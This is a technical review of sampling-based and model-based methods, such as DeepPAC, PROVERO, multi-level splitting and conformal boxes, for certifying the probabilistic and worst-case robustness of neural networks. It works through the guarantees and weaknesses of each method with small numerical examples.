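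With more pixels, losing the direction can hide a difference in worst-case robustness. The linear margin with 784 weights of 1 or −1 and a starting value of 7.84 has a worst-case radius of 0.01. A second margin has the same starting value, but its weights are 4 or −4 on 49 of the pixels and zero on the rest. Its squared weights also add up to 784, so under uniform noise the two margins have the same standard deviation and almost the same bell-shaped distribution. No test on a few thousand sampled margins could reliably tell them apart. Yet the second margin's absolute weights add up to 196 instead of 784, so its worst-case radius is 0.04. A ball of radius 0.03 therefore contains adversarial examples for the first margin but not for the second.

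This is the critics' best point, but it concerns worst-case robustness, which the earlier certificates don't cover. The positions of the samples are irrelevant to estimating the share of the ball that the network gets wrong.

### Where the outputs lie

In their follow-up on random input uncertainty, Anderson and Sojoudi also write that their first method "completely ignores the aspect of localizing the outputs". Localizing the outputs means finding a region that contains the network's scores, taken together as a point, with probability at least 1 − ε. A margin doesn't do this. The two-pixel classifier scores the original image 1.2 for "light" and 0.8 for "dark", but scores of 101.2 and 100.8 would have the same margin.

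Their new method fits a region to the sampled outputs and certifies the network if the whole region is safe. The lowest safety level in the region, which for a classifier is the lowest margin, is a valid lower bound on m*, because at least a share 1 − ε of the outputs lie in the region and so have at least that margin. Among the regions of a chosen shape that contain all the samples, the method picks the one that maximises

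(lowest safety level in the region) − κ × (a measure of the region's size).

The penalty κ decides how much the tester cares about a tight location. (Anderson and Sojoudi write λ for κ.)

Their first method is the special case in which κ is zero and the regions are half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary). A half-space has a finite lowest margin only if its boundary is parallel to the line where the two scores tie. The only choice left is how far to push the boundary into the safe side, and it meets a sample at m̂. The region extends without limit away from the boundary, so it gives almost no information about where the outputs are.

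Tightening the location can cost very little. In the experiment that used 291 samples, Anderson and Sojoudi fitted ellipses to a network's two outputs. Without a penalty, the ellipse was far too large but certified a safety level of 42.72. With κ = 1, it fitted the outputs much more closely and still certified 42.48. (They took the shape of the ellipses from the same samples. The theorem assumes a shape fixed beforehand, so strictly they should have drawn separate samples for it.)

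A large penalty can also prevent certification. In their later journal paper, they tested a controller for a network of ten linked nodes, in which random faults remove some of the links the controller uses. The certified safety level was 0.0058 without a penalty and 0.0054 with κ = 1. With κ = 100 it fell to −0.0061, so the method could no longer certify the system.

A simpler example shows why. A small network turns negative inputs into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. Its inputs fill a diamond centred on (1, 0) that extends 1 unit from the centre along each axis, and its output is safe if the second coordinate is at least −0.5. That coordinate is never negative, so every output is safe. But the outputs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the smallest circle around that triangle reaches down to −1, below the safe limit. A tester who locates the outputs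 first and then checks the circle therefore gets no certificate. Anderson and Sojoudi's combined method, with κ = 0.1, chooses a larger circle placed higher up. Calculated for the full triangle, this circle has a radius of about 1.5 and a lowest point of about −0.37, so it passes.

They present this as a reason to combine the two goals, but it is an equally good argument for the method they were criticising. About half of the inputs have a negative second coordinate, which becomes zero, so the smallest sampled safety level would almost certainly be 0.5, the true minimum. In the journal paper, Anderson and Sojoudi went back to half-spaces for their comparisons with PROVEN on image classifiers. Location is useful to an engineer who needs to know what a controller will do, but it adds nothing to a classifier's certificate.

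### Is PAC-model robustness a stronger property?

Li and colleagues present PAC-model robustness as stronger than probabilistic robustness. In *TRAJPAC*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted DeepPAC to networks that forecast where pedestrians will walk. They call PAC-model robustness "far stronger" than what hypothesis tests or confidence intervals establish, because a fitted model serves as evidence for it.

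One direction is easy to prove. Suppose that h is a PAC model with band λ and that h(x) − λ is positive everywhere in the ball. Wherever h is within λ of the margin,

g(x) ≥ h(x) − λ > 0,

so the network is right. This covers at least a share 1 − ε of the ball, so the network is probabilistically robust with the same ε. The confidence carries over as well, because the argument relies on a single random event, that the band holds.

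The converse is almost true too, which Li and colleagues don't mention. The definition asks only that some model and some band exist, and it puts no limit on how wide the band may be. Suppose the margin is at least t on a share 1 − ε of the ball, where t is a small positive number. Choose a constant M at least as large as the highest margin in the ball, and set

h(x) = M and λ = M − t.

Wherever the margin is at least t, it lies between t and M, so it is within M − t of the constant M. This makes h a PAC model. Its lower edge is M − (M − t) = t, which is positive, so the network is PAC-model robust. Requiring the model to be affine makes no difference, because a constant is an affine function with zero weights.

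The argument can fail only for networks with an error rate of exactly ε. If the error rate is lower, a small enough t exists. The first version of the paper doesn't have this exception, because it counts a margin of zero as safe, so t can be zero.

In the two-pixel ball at r = 0.11, the margins run from −0.04 to 0.84, and about 0.93% of the square has a margin below 0.02. With ε = 0.01, the constant 0.84 with a band of 0.82 is therefore a PAC model. Its lower edge is 0.02, so the classifier counts as PAC-model robust, even though the perfect model, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 with no band, has a lower edge of −0.04 and fails.

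The same trick works on samples. A tester can convert a network's scores into probabilities without changing any of its answers, and then no margin exceeds 1. If the tester fixes the constant at 1 before sampling, the narrowest band that covers all the samples is 1 − m̂, and its lower edge is m̂, the smallest sampled margin. Only the band is unknown, so 688 samples are enough. Whenever Anderson and Sojoudi's smallest margin is positive, their certificate is also a certificate of PAC-model robustness, with a witness. So the existence of a witness is not evidence of a stronger property.

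### Where the extra strictness comes from

DeepPAC is nevertheless a stricter test in practice, because it looks for the affine model with the narrowest band and checks the lower edge of that band.

How this compares with a constant follows from one line of reasoning. If a model's band covers every sample, then each sampled margin satisfies

g(xᵢ) ≥ h(xᵢ) − λ ≥ lower edge.

The lower edge therefore cannot be above m̂. If it is positive, so are all the sampled margins, and the ball also passes the smallest-margin test and the zero-error test on the same samples. This holds for any kind of model. The only way a richer model can change the best constant's results is by turning passes into failures.

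Li and colleagues describe DeepPAC as "model-based and thus more accurate". That may be right for worst-case robustness. In the linear example with 784 equal weights, at ten times the worst-case radius, the network passes under the best constant model but fails under an exact affine model, which accounts for the error at the worst corner. The claim is wrong for probabilistic robustness, because random perturbations in that ball almost never cause an error, so the network should pass.

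The tightest affine model isn't a reliable guide to the worst case either. The first version of the DeepPAC paper includes a tiny network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.4, Li and colleagues fitted a model to 55 samples. The model's lower edge is about 1.6 at the corner (1, −1), so the network passed even though it misclassifies that corner. With ε = 0.01 and 2,182 samples, the band more than doubled in width and the network failed. An ε of 0.4 is far more lenient than anyone would use in practice, but the example shows that even the best-fitting model can pass a ball with an adversarial example at the most obvious point to check.

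Zhang and colleagues accept this. When a forecaster passes, they don't look for a counterexample, because a counterexample "does not violate the PAC-model robustness". As evidence that their passes are sound in practice, they report that PGD attacks on two of the four forecasters never succeeded in a case that had passed. But they also report using their fitted models to find counterexamples that PGD had missed, so a failed PGD attack is weak evidence that a pass is sound. The evidence also supports only the fitting procedure, not the definition.

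In their journal paper, Anderson and Sojoudi criticize DeepPAC because affine approximation is, they argue, a worst-case technique, and they say their experiments show that it gives loose bounds as the noise grows. Those experiments tested PROVEN, whose affine bound must hold everywhere in the ball. DeepPAC fits its model to samples and allows exceptions, so the looseness they measured doesn't directly apply to it. The objection does apply to DeepPAC's last step, which uses the worst point of the fitted model to judge the network. Anderson and Sojoudi regard random noise and attacks as separate problems that need separate methods, and on that view there is no reason to judge robustness to random noise by the worst point.

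## Did replacing the constant with an affine model do better?

To test a ball, DeepPAC records the network's margins on random inputs, fits an affine function h to them, and computes the minimum of h minus its error band over the ball. The idea came from work on control systems. In *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had used a learned model plus a band to bound the paths of a system whose equations are unknown, and Xue later co-authored DeepPAC.

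### Fitting the model and checking its worst corner

The fit solves this problem:

minimise λ, subject to |h(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≤ λ for every sample xᵢ.

The unknowns are the constant in h, one weight per pixel, and λ. They enter every constraint linearly, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly unless it is very large.

An affine function on a cube is lowest at a corner, the one where every pixel has moved by r against its weight. The model's lower edge is therefore

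h(x̂) − r‖w‖₁ − λ,

and the ball passes if this is positive. The same corner is also a candidate adversarial example, which a tester can try on the real network.

Li and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. (It isn't the network from the first version of their paper, which failed at these settings.) With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and four unknowns, the scenario formula requires 2,182 samples. In terms of the margin, the result is

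h(x) = 22.405 − 2.8x₁ + 9.095x₂, with λ = 9.821.

The lowest corner is (1, −1), where h is 10.510 and the lower edge is 0.689, so the network passes.

The example is small enough to check by hand. With the weights that Li and colleagues give, one of the two hidden units never switches on in this square, and the margin is

g(x) = 24 − 6 × ReLU(3x₁ − 10x₂ − 9).

The network's margin stays at 24 over about 93% of the square and drops towards one corner, reaching exactly zero at (1, −1). Li and colleagues' definition counts a tie as an adversarial example, so the network is not worst-case robust. The tool evaluates the lower edge at that corner and gets 0.689, which is above the true value. An affine model fitted to the whole square, instead of to samples, would have a band of 10.154 and a lower edge of zero.

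Raising the second output's bias by 0.6 lowers every margin by 0.6 and turns the tie into an error. On the same samples, the fit's weights and band stay the same, the lower edge becomes 0.089, and the network still passes. But it now misclassifies a triangle at the corner that covers about 0.004% of the square. Counting also misses the triangle, because no sampled margin lies below the lower edge.

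### Making the program small enough

For an MNIST image, a single program covering all nine rival classes has 9 × 785 = 7,065 coefficients, plus the band. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires about 1.4 million samples. Even at ε = 0.4, with about 35,000 samples and more than 630,000 constraints, Li and colleagues ran out of memory with 10 GB available, so they used three shortcuts.

The tool can fit each rival class separately, which gives nine programs with 786 unknowns each. For ImageNet, which has 999 rivals, the tool can instead fit the margin over whichever rival scores highest. That takes a single program, but this margin is less linear because the highest-scoring rival changes from input to input.

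The tool then uses a method called focused learning. It makes a rough fit to a first set of samples, then refits only the coefficients with the largest absolute values on a second set, holding the rest fixed. With 8,000 samples in the second set, the formula allows the tool to refit 32 coefficients at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 inputs, too many even for a rough fit. Stepwise splitting divides the picture into 32 × 32 cells of 7 × 7 pixels. The pixels in each cell share one weight per colour, which leaves 3,072 weights. The tool then takes the quarter of the cells with the largest weights, splits each into four, and fits again. It does this six times, with 20,000 samples each time.

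### Where the guarantee comes from

Separate fits weaken the guarantee because the error rates and risks of the nine fits add up. The tool therefore draws fresh samples and sets λ to the largest error any fitted function makes on them. Since λ is then the only unknown, the scenario formula requires just 1,582 samples at the usual settings. This is Anderson and Sojoudi's method with the model's largest error in place of the network's smallest margin, and as before, 688 samples would be enough.

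This step works for any h, as long as the tester fixes it before drawing the fresh samples. The band is valid whether h comes from a regression, a coarse grid of shared weights or a guess, so the shortcuts don't weaken the guarantee, though a bad guess makes the band wide. On ImageNet the tool used 121,600 samples. Six rounds of fitting used 120,000 of them, and the other 1,600 presumably set the band, so the guarantee depends on just over 1% of the samples.

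The guarantee is also still that, with confidence 1 − δ, the network is right on at least a share 1 − ε of the ball. The other 120,000 samples help choose the slopes, which determine how far the model falls at its worst corner, where there are no samples.

### The comparison with PROVERO

Li and colleagues searched for the largest radius that each tool would pass on 12 MNIST networks, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. ERAN gave a lower bound on the worst-case radius, and PGD gave an upper bound. PROVERO's radii were far larger than the other tools' in every case. Most were above 100 grey levels out of 255, and larger than radii at which PGD had already found adversarial examples. DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between ERAN's and PGD's.

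DeepPAC also ranked the networks plausibly. Of 25 images, 24 had a larger radius on a convolutional network than on a fully connected one, and 21 had an even larger radius on a convolutional network trained with a defence.

On three CIFAR-10 networks, Li and colleagues fixed the radius at 2, 4, 6 or 8 grey levels and counted how many of 100 images passed. PROVERO passed more images than PGD failed to attack, so some of the images it passed were not robust, and its pass rate hardly changed with the radius. ERAN verified few images, if any, at 4 or above. DeepPAC's results were again in between.

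These results are good evidence that DeepPAC's radius is close to the worst-case radius. But a radius between the two bounds can still be too large, because only ERAN's bound is proved safe.

They are not evidence that PROVERO was wrong, because "accurate" here means close to the worst-case radius, which PROVERO doesn't claim to estimate. For a linear margin with 784 equal weights, a certificate with ε = 0.01 can be true at 21 times the worst-case radius. If the nearest adversarial example is five grey levels away, a correct test of probabilistic robustness should report a radius of about 100.

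Li and colleagues nevertheless write that their method, DeepPAC, "significantly improves the PAC robustness bound". PAC robustness is their name for the probabilistic property, and DeepPAC is the less accurate tool for measuring it because it stops near the worst-case radius.

The more natural comparison is with a plain estimate of the slopes. Dividing the image's margin by the sum of its absolute slopes gives the exact worst-case radius when the margin is linear. On MNIST, estimating the slopes takes at most 785 runs of the network, while DeepPAC used 10,000 samples across its two phases. DeepPAC may well do better because its fit covers the whole ball and includes a band, but Li and colleagues didn't compare the two.

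Li and colleagues also compare each tool's radii with DeepGini, an index of how unsure a network is about the original image. All three tools give smaller radii to images with a higher index. DeepPAC's correlation is the strongest on the four networks trained with defences, at −0.74 on one of them against −0.39 for PROVERO. They take this as support for their tool. But PROVERO's correlation is stronger than DeepPAC's on six of the eight undefended networks, and DeepGini measures uncertainty rather than robustness.

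### Why ε and δ barely matter

Li and colleagues varied ε, δ and the number of first-phase samples on five CIFAR-10 images and three networks. These are the average radii over the 15 combinations, in grey levels:

| ε | δ | 20,000 first-phase samples | 5,000 first-phase samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Loosening ε tenfold or δ a hundredfold changed only 6 of 60 radii, each by one grey level, and two of the six decreased. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the affine model converges well.

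That may be so, but it also shows that the tool measures worst-case robustness, not probabilistic robustness. The true probabilistic radius should grow when the tester tolerates ten times as many errors, by about 80% for a linear margin with many similar weights. The worst-case radius doesn't depend on ε, the tolerated error rate.

The tool uses ε and δ only to set the size of the second sample, which is about 11,600 at ε = 0.01 and 1,160 at ε = 0.1 when it refits 50 coefficients. That size affects the band mainly through the largest error in the sample. If the errors are roughly normal, taking ten times as many samples raises the largest error by less than a fifth. The fall to the worst corner depends on the slopes, and most of those come from the first phase, whose size the tester chooses separately.

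Cutting the first phase from 20,000 samples to 5,000 lowered 11 of the 15 radii at the strictest settings, by up to three grey levels. This is probably because each slope has some random error. At the worst corner, the model adds up the absolute values of the slopes, so the errors tend to accumulate instead of cancelling, and the predicted fall is too large. This mistake is on the cautious side, but the radii may not have settled even at 20,000 samples. The certificate also doesn't include the number of first-phase samples, which the radii depend on most.

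### ImageNet and a commercial service

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues tested two ResNet50 networks, both trained to resist PGD, at a radius of 4 grey levels. With a subset of ten classes, their method certified 30 of 50 images on one network and 29 on the other, taking about 29 minutes per image. PGD found one adversarial example per network, so about 20 images on each were neither certified nor shown to be vulnerable. With all 1,000 classes and the margin measured against the highest-scoring other class, the method certified 10 and 6 of 50 images, taking about 13 minutes per image.

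They report that DeepPAC's 121,600 samples compare well with PROVERO's 737,297 on another ImageNet network, VGG16. But the PROVERO figure, from Baluta and colleagues, probably combines several queries, some with θ and τ as low as 0.001. PROVERO's published formulas give at most about 55,500 samples per query when δ = 0.001 and θ and τ are both 0.005, so that a "Yes" rules out error rates above 0.01. At equal settings, PROVERO therefore needs fewer than half as many samples as DeepPAC, and the zero-error test needs 688. DeepPAC's test is stricter, which is a reasonable use of the extra samples.

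Stepwise splitting has its own weakness, because weights within a cell can cancel out. Suppose neighbouring pixels have weights of 1 and −1 in a checkerboard. In a cell where they balance, the best shared weight is zero, so the model is flat there and the tool has no basis for splitting the cell. If this happens in every cell, the affine model reduces to a constant. With 784 such pixels and a starting margin of 7.84, a ball with ten times the worst-case radius would typically pass, with a lower edge of about 2.3. This weakness may have mattered less in the ImageNet experiment, because training against attacks tends to give networks smoother patterns of weights.

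The method's main practical strength is that its fitted model can show where to look for an adversarial example, which neither certificate based on a constant model can do. Li and colleagues tested Baidu's image-recognition service on a photograph of a dandelion, using a radius of 5 grey levels and 49,600 samples. The ball failed certification, and the worst corner of the fitted model turned out to be a real adversarial example, for which the service's top label was "sky". The example is mild, though, because the service had already given "sky" a score of 0.600 on the original, against 0.758 for "dandelion". The picture presumably contains both, and the attack reversed their ranking.

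### Extrapolating to corners that nobody sampled

The method's last step extrapolates far beyond the samples. With 784 equal weights, the worst corner is 48.5 standard deviations from the centre along the weight vector, while the most extreme of 10,000 random samples is about four. Curvature too slight to notice in the samples can therefore cause a large error at the corner.

Take the linear margin with 784 weights of 1 or −1 and a starting value of 7.84, at a radius of 0.005, half its worst-case radius. Write s for w·u, the linear effect of a perturbation, and bend the margin slightly:

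g = 7.84 + s − 0.3s².

In 10,000 random samples, the added term never much exceeds 0.03. An affine model that recovers the slopes fits every sample to within about 0.015 and gives a lower bound of about 3.9 on the margin, so the ball passes. At the worst corner, s is −3.92, the added term lowers the margin by 4.6, and the true margin is −0.69. Counting misclassified samples would not find this error, because the nearest misclassified inputs are 46 standard deviations from the mean.

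A sound extrapolation needs a limit on the curvature that holds everywhere in the ball. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026), a paper on hypothesis testing, gives such a rule. If the margin departs from its affine approximation by at most (K/2)‖u‖² for every perturbation u of size up to r, then it is at least

m − Gr − (K/2)r²,

where m is the starting margin, G measures the steepness of the slope, and the size of u is a weighted Euclidean length. DeepPAC's band isn't a limit of this kind, since it can fail on a share ε of the ball, and that share may include the worst corner.

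In the curved example, running the network once on that corner would expose the error. DeepPAC has already computed the corner, so this check makes sense even when a ball passes.

That check doesn't catch errors elsewhere. Take the two-pixel classifier at r = 0.05, whose lowest margin is 0.2, and cut a small diamond-shaped dent into its margin:

g(x) = 2(x₁ + x₂) − 2 − 2000 × ReLU(0.0005 − |x₁ − 0.62| − |x₂ − 0.62|).

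A handful of ReLUs can produce this function. At the centre of the dent the margin is −0.52, so the network is clearly wrong there, but the dent takes up only 0.005% of the square. About nine times out of ten, none of 2,182 samples lands in it. DeepPAC's affine model then fits the samples perfectly, with a band of zero and a lower edge of 0.2, and the network classifies the worst corner correctly when the tester runs it. The network also passes the zero-error test. With 784 pixels, the dent wouldn't have to be narrow for sampling to miss it, because one that covers the darker half of every pixel's range takes up only about one part in 10²³⁶ of the ball.

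None of this violates the certificate, which allows errors on 1% of the ball. But a pass is evidence about the worst case only if the network is nearly affine throughout the ball. Li and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that a network is differentiable almost everywhere and so behaves much like an affine function in a small enough ball. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results suggest that ordinary networks are close enough to affine at radii of a few grey levels. The assumption is riskier for larger balls, and it would be a poor one for a network designed to pass the test.

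### Later work on fitted models

As of late 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison with PROVERO. But several later papers use a fitted model with a sampled band, and they show where this approach helps.

Pedestrian forecasting is an easier setting than images because the forecaster takes only two coordinates for each of eight past positions per person. For one person, with equal weights, the worst corner is 7 standard deviations out instead of 48.5. Zhang and colleagues let each position shift by up to 3 centimetres and compared the worst forecasting error predicted by the affine model with the largest error in the samples. When error was measured against the path the pedestrian actually took, the predicted worst error was on average 0.20 to 0.38 metres higher than the largest sampled error. The limit for a pass was 1 metre. PGD attacks on two of the forecasters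 never produced an error larger than predicted, so the extrapolation held in these tests. The attacks also failed in the cases that the tool left undecided, which suggests that some of the extra strictness was unnecessary.

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with DeepPAC, dropped the affine form the year before the pedestrian study. It trained a small neural network to predict how close a simulated self-driving car comes to other road users, given about a dozen settings such as speeds and weather. A formal verifier can check a network this small over its whole input range, which replaces evaluating the affine model at its worst corner. The paper also used an attack to find the settings where the network's predictions are most extreme, and added simulations there to its training data. This directly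 addresses the lack of samples at the extremes. The band again comes from the one-variable bound.

Their experiments also show how much a single run can change the largest error. In one scenario, one abnormal run among 3,000 raised the band from 0.71 to 13.44. The car had stopped in the middle of the road for no reason, leaving an unusually large gap to the pedestrian ahead. They discarded such runs, so strictly their guarantee covers only driving without this fault. They may not have needed to, because driving is unsafe only when the gap is too small. A band that limited errors in that direction alone would have been unaffected by a car that kept too far away, apart from any effect on the training.

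*RRISE* (2026) applied a similar approach to randomized smoothing. A fast model predicts the certified radius, and separate calibration data limit how much it can overestimate the radius.

Segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, are a harder test. The simplest sampling method draws a box around all the sampled scores, which becomes very loose when there are millions of scores. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* instead trains a small ReLU network to imitate the large one, computes every output the small network can produce, and widens that set by a box around the sampled differences between the two networks. These differences are usually much smaller than the scores, so the final bound is tighter.

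But this works only when few pixels can change. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, from the same group, report in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) that as more pixels can change, the small network becomes infeasible to train, and computing its outputs runs out of time or memory. They replaced it with a "clipping block", which moves the large network's output to the nearest point in the region spanned by earlier sampled outputs. They then use a second set of samples to bound how far outputs can lie from that region.

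With 8,000 samples in the second set, the method guarantees an error rate of at most 0.1% with 99.7% confidence, the same guarantee as counting errors in 8,000 samples and allowing one. It handled changes to entire street scenes, with about two million input values, in about 18 minutes on average. But the new region comes entirely from sampled outputs, so the method no longer predicts what happens at an unsampled corner.

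## Can the discarded scores be used in other ways?

After 688 samples without an error, you can't tell from the count whether a network errs on one perturbation in a thousand or one in a trillion. The margins may help, because samples that nearly failed can indicate where the failures are and how common they might be. DeepPAC uses this information in its affine model. Other methods steer the sampling towards failures, fit a curve to the margins, enclose the network's outputs in a region, or pass information from the samples to a formal verifier.

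### Steering samples towards failure

Webb and colleagues' technique, multi-level splitting, breaks a very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. With the settings that Webb and colleagues used most, it works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the ball and compute their margins.
2. Find the cut-off below which the lowest tenth of the margins lie, and discard the other inputs.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
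4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, refusing any step that leaves the ball or takes the margin back above the cut-off.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the cut-off reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the estimated error rate by 0.1, and the last round multiplies it by the share of inputs the network gets wrong.

For the linear margin with 784 equal weights and a starting value of 7.84, about six perturbations in ten million cause an error at a radius of 0.1. The cut-offs would be about 5.8, 4.1, 2.8, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.2. In the seventh round, about 62% of the inputs would have negative margins, so the estimate would be 0.1⁶ × 0.62. In the ideal case, it would typically be within about 7% of the true rate. The run takes about 60 million evaluations of the network, mostly for the small steps, while plain sampling would need about 300 million for the same accuracy. The advantage grows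 quickly for rarer failures, because splitting needs only one more round for an event ten times rarer, while plain sampling needs ten times as many evaluations.

On the small collision-detection network, splitting found counterexamples for all 172 properties, while plain sampling missed them for 8 properties even with ten billion samples per property. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

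An estimated error rate can show changes that a pass-or-fail result would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network's error rate while training it with a defence against perturbations of up to 0.1. The rate at radius 0.2 fell, but at 0.3 robustness began to worsen after about 20 passes through the training data.

### Why splitting lacks a guarantee

Baluta and colleagues objected that splitting has no formal guarantee. Webb and colleagues cite a theorem that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs. But the theorem assumes that after each round, the 10,000 inputs are perfect random draws from the part of the ball below the cut-off. Copies that have taken 1,000 small steps only approximate such draws, and nobody knows in advance how many steps are enough. On MNIST, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy, but CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many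 input values, needed more.

The approximation can fail badly if lower margins lead away from the failures. Suppose the margin falls as pixels darken but stays positive even at the darkest corner of the ball. Suppose also that the network fails whenever 30 particular pixels are all in the brighter half of their ranges, which happens about once in a billion draws. Each round of splitting selects darker images and so moves the samples away from these failures. With perfect draws, the failing inputs' share of the survivors would still grow tenfold per round until most survivors were failing inputs, but with small steps almost no run would find one, so the estimate would almost always be zero.

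Repeating the run wouldn't expose the problem, because runs that all miss the same failures still agree with each other. Webb and colleagues found very little variation across 30 repeats, but their better evidence is that splitting matched plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for both to work. This match supports splitting on those networks at those failure rates, but not at the much lower rates where it is most useful.

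A result of zero can also be misleading. If a network makes no errors, the cut-off never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop the run once the estimate falls below a preset minimum, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in the defence experiment. They point out that any later estimate would have been even lower, but the true error rate could still be higher, as with the 30 bright pixels. A non-zero result is more reliable because the run ends with actual inputs that the network gets wrong.

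Tit, Furon and Rousset refined the method in 2021 with a version of splitting that replaces only the sample farthest from failure at each step. In the ideal case, the number of replacements before the cut-off reaches zero follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), where N is the number of samples and p the error rate, which gives a confidence interval. For the linear example with N = 1,000, the run would take about 14,300 replacements, and a 99.9% upper limit would be about 45% above the estimate. This answers part of the objection, since the user can now set a confidence level, but the formula still depends on every replacement being an independent, perfect draw.

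### Sampling around the likeliest failures

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, prove a theorem using the network's internals. Their method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that produces failures more often than the real noise does, then corrects for the difference. If a failing input is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution than under the real noise, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

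The new distribution is hard to choose. For Gaussian noise, they search for the failing input with the highest probability density and centre the new samples there. If other failures lie in different directions, they search again, excluding the half of the space that the earlier point already covers, and draw from a mixture centred on all the points found. If the mixture omits one of these points, a sample may still occasionally land in the region around it, and its correction factor can be so large that this one sample dominates the estimate.

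Importance sampling can need far fewer draws than plain sampling. With Gaussian noise of the same variance in place of the uniform noise, the error rate in the linear example is still about six in ten million. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 160 million draws with plain sampling, but only about 550 with importance sampling centred on the most likely failure.

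Bai and colleagues prove that as failures become rarer, the number of samples their method needs for a given relative accuracy grows far more slowly than the number plain sampling needs, which grows exponentially. The theorem covers networks built from piecewise linear parts such as ReLUs, with Gaussian noise or mixtures of Gaussians. It describes how the number of samples grows, and doesn't by itself put an upper limit on a particular network's error rate.

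Another drawback is that the method must find the likeliest failing input before it can start sampling. If the noise has the same variance in every pixel, this input is the adversarial example nearest to the original image in Euclidean distance, so finding it is a worst-case problem. Bai and colleagues solve it with mixed integer programming, an exact optimisation technique that verifiers also use, so the method loses much of sampling's ability to handle large networks.

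### Fitting a curve to the scores

A tester can also try to estimate how the scores are distributed and calculate the chance of an error from that estimate. Levy and Katz's tool RoMA transforms the sampled scores so that they look closer to normally distributed, then fits a normal distribution to them.

Fitting a curve to the scores is attractive because it can yield a very small error rate from a few hundred samples. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) cites aviation guidance that accepts "extremely improbable" failures at a rate of up to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. To certify an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per perturbation by counting, with δ = 0.001, a tester would need about 6.9 billion error-free samples, whereas a fitted curve can produce an estimate that small from 688 samples.

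When the assumption holds, the figure is reasonable. In the linear example with uniform noise, the margins have a mean of 7.84 and a standard deviation of about 1.62, so zero lies 4.85 standard deviations below the mean. A normal curve with these values gives the correct error rate of about six in ten million. Although the tester has to estimate both values from only 688 samples, the result will usually be within a factor of about four of the true rate.

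When the assumption of normality fails, the estimated error rate can be too high or too low. The two-pixel classifier's margins follow a triangular distribution, whose tails end abruptly, and a normal fit errs on the cautious side. At r = 0.09 the fit gives an error rate of about 0.3%, but the classifier makes no errors. At r = 0.11 the fit gives 1.3%, but the true rate is 0.4%.

A small, separate group of failures causes a more serious mistake. Suppose the network in the linear example also has a fault that makes it fail on one perturbation in 1,000. About half the time, none of the 688 samples triggers the fault. The sampled margins then look normally distributed, and the fit still gives an error rate of about six in ten million, which is about 1,600 times too low. Neither a normality test nor a transformation would help, because both depend on the same samples. The zero-error test would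 also pass on those samples, but the tester would conclude only that the error rate is at most 1%, which is true.

### A bound that still needs a guess

CC-Cert uses a Chernoff–Cramér bound, which doesn't assume a particular curve. Let L be the amount by which a random perturbation lowers the margin, and let m be the starting margin. For every positive number t,

P(L ≥ m) ≤ E[exp(tL)] / exp(tm),

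where E stands for the average over all perturbations. The tester can choose the t that gives the lowest bound. In the linear example the best t is 3, and the bound is about eight in a million. That is 13 times the true error rate, but it is a valid upper limit.

However, the tester doesn't know E[exp(tL)] and has to estimate it from samples. If the samples contain no errors, every sampled loss is below m, so exp(tL)/exp(tm) gets closer to zero for every sample as t increases. A tester who chooses t using the same samples can therefore make the "bound" as small as desired.

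Fixing t = 3 beforehand doesn't solve the problem. Most of the average comes from losses near 7.84, and 688 samples will almost never include one. The estimated bound would typically be around five in ten million, which is below the true rate of six in ten million. Any certificate of this kind therefore needs a further assumption that limits how widely exp(tL) can vary. A normal fit also depends on an assumption about the same rare, large losses.

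Katz and Levy's later method, DEM, is more cautious about modelling failures. It checks individual answers while a system is running. It draws random perturbations of the input, counts how many keep the same label, and refers the answer to a person if the count is too low. Katz and colleagues considered modelling the distribution of adversarial inputs instead, but concluded that current statistical tools can't determine it. They choose DEM's radius and threshold by trying combinations on ordinary images and on images altered by known attacks. This avoids fitting a curve, but the threshold may not work against an attack that behaves differently from those.

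### Putting the outputs in a box

Conformal inference makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It ranks the errors of a prediction on fresh samples and uses one of the largest as a limit for future errors. Hashemi and colleagues apply it to segmentation networks, starting with a "naive" method that encloses all the network's scores in a box.

The tester uses a first batch of samples to set the centre and proportions of the box. The centre is the average value of each score, and the proportions come from each score's largest deviation from that average. For every sample in a second batch, the tester divides each score's deviation by that score's largest deviation in the first batch and records only the highest ratio. The tester then sorts these ratios, picks one near the top, and scales every side of the box by it.

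The box is a constant model with a separate constant and band for each score, and counting again gives its guarantee. For their largest images, street scenes from Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues used the second-largest ratio from 921 samples, which corresponds to allowing one error. With ε = 0.01 this gives 99.9% confidence, although they state only 99.7%.

A box loses information that the smallest margin keeps. Suppose two scores are 1.2 + u and 0.8 + u, where u varies between −0.5 and 0.5 from one perturbation to the next. The margin is always 0.4, but the box spans 0.7 to 1.7 for the higher score and 0.3 to 1.3 for the lower. These ranges overlap, so a tester who looks only at the box can't tell which class will score higher.

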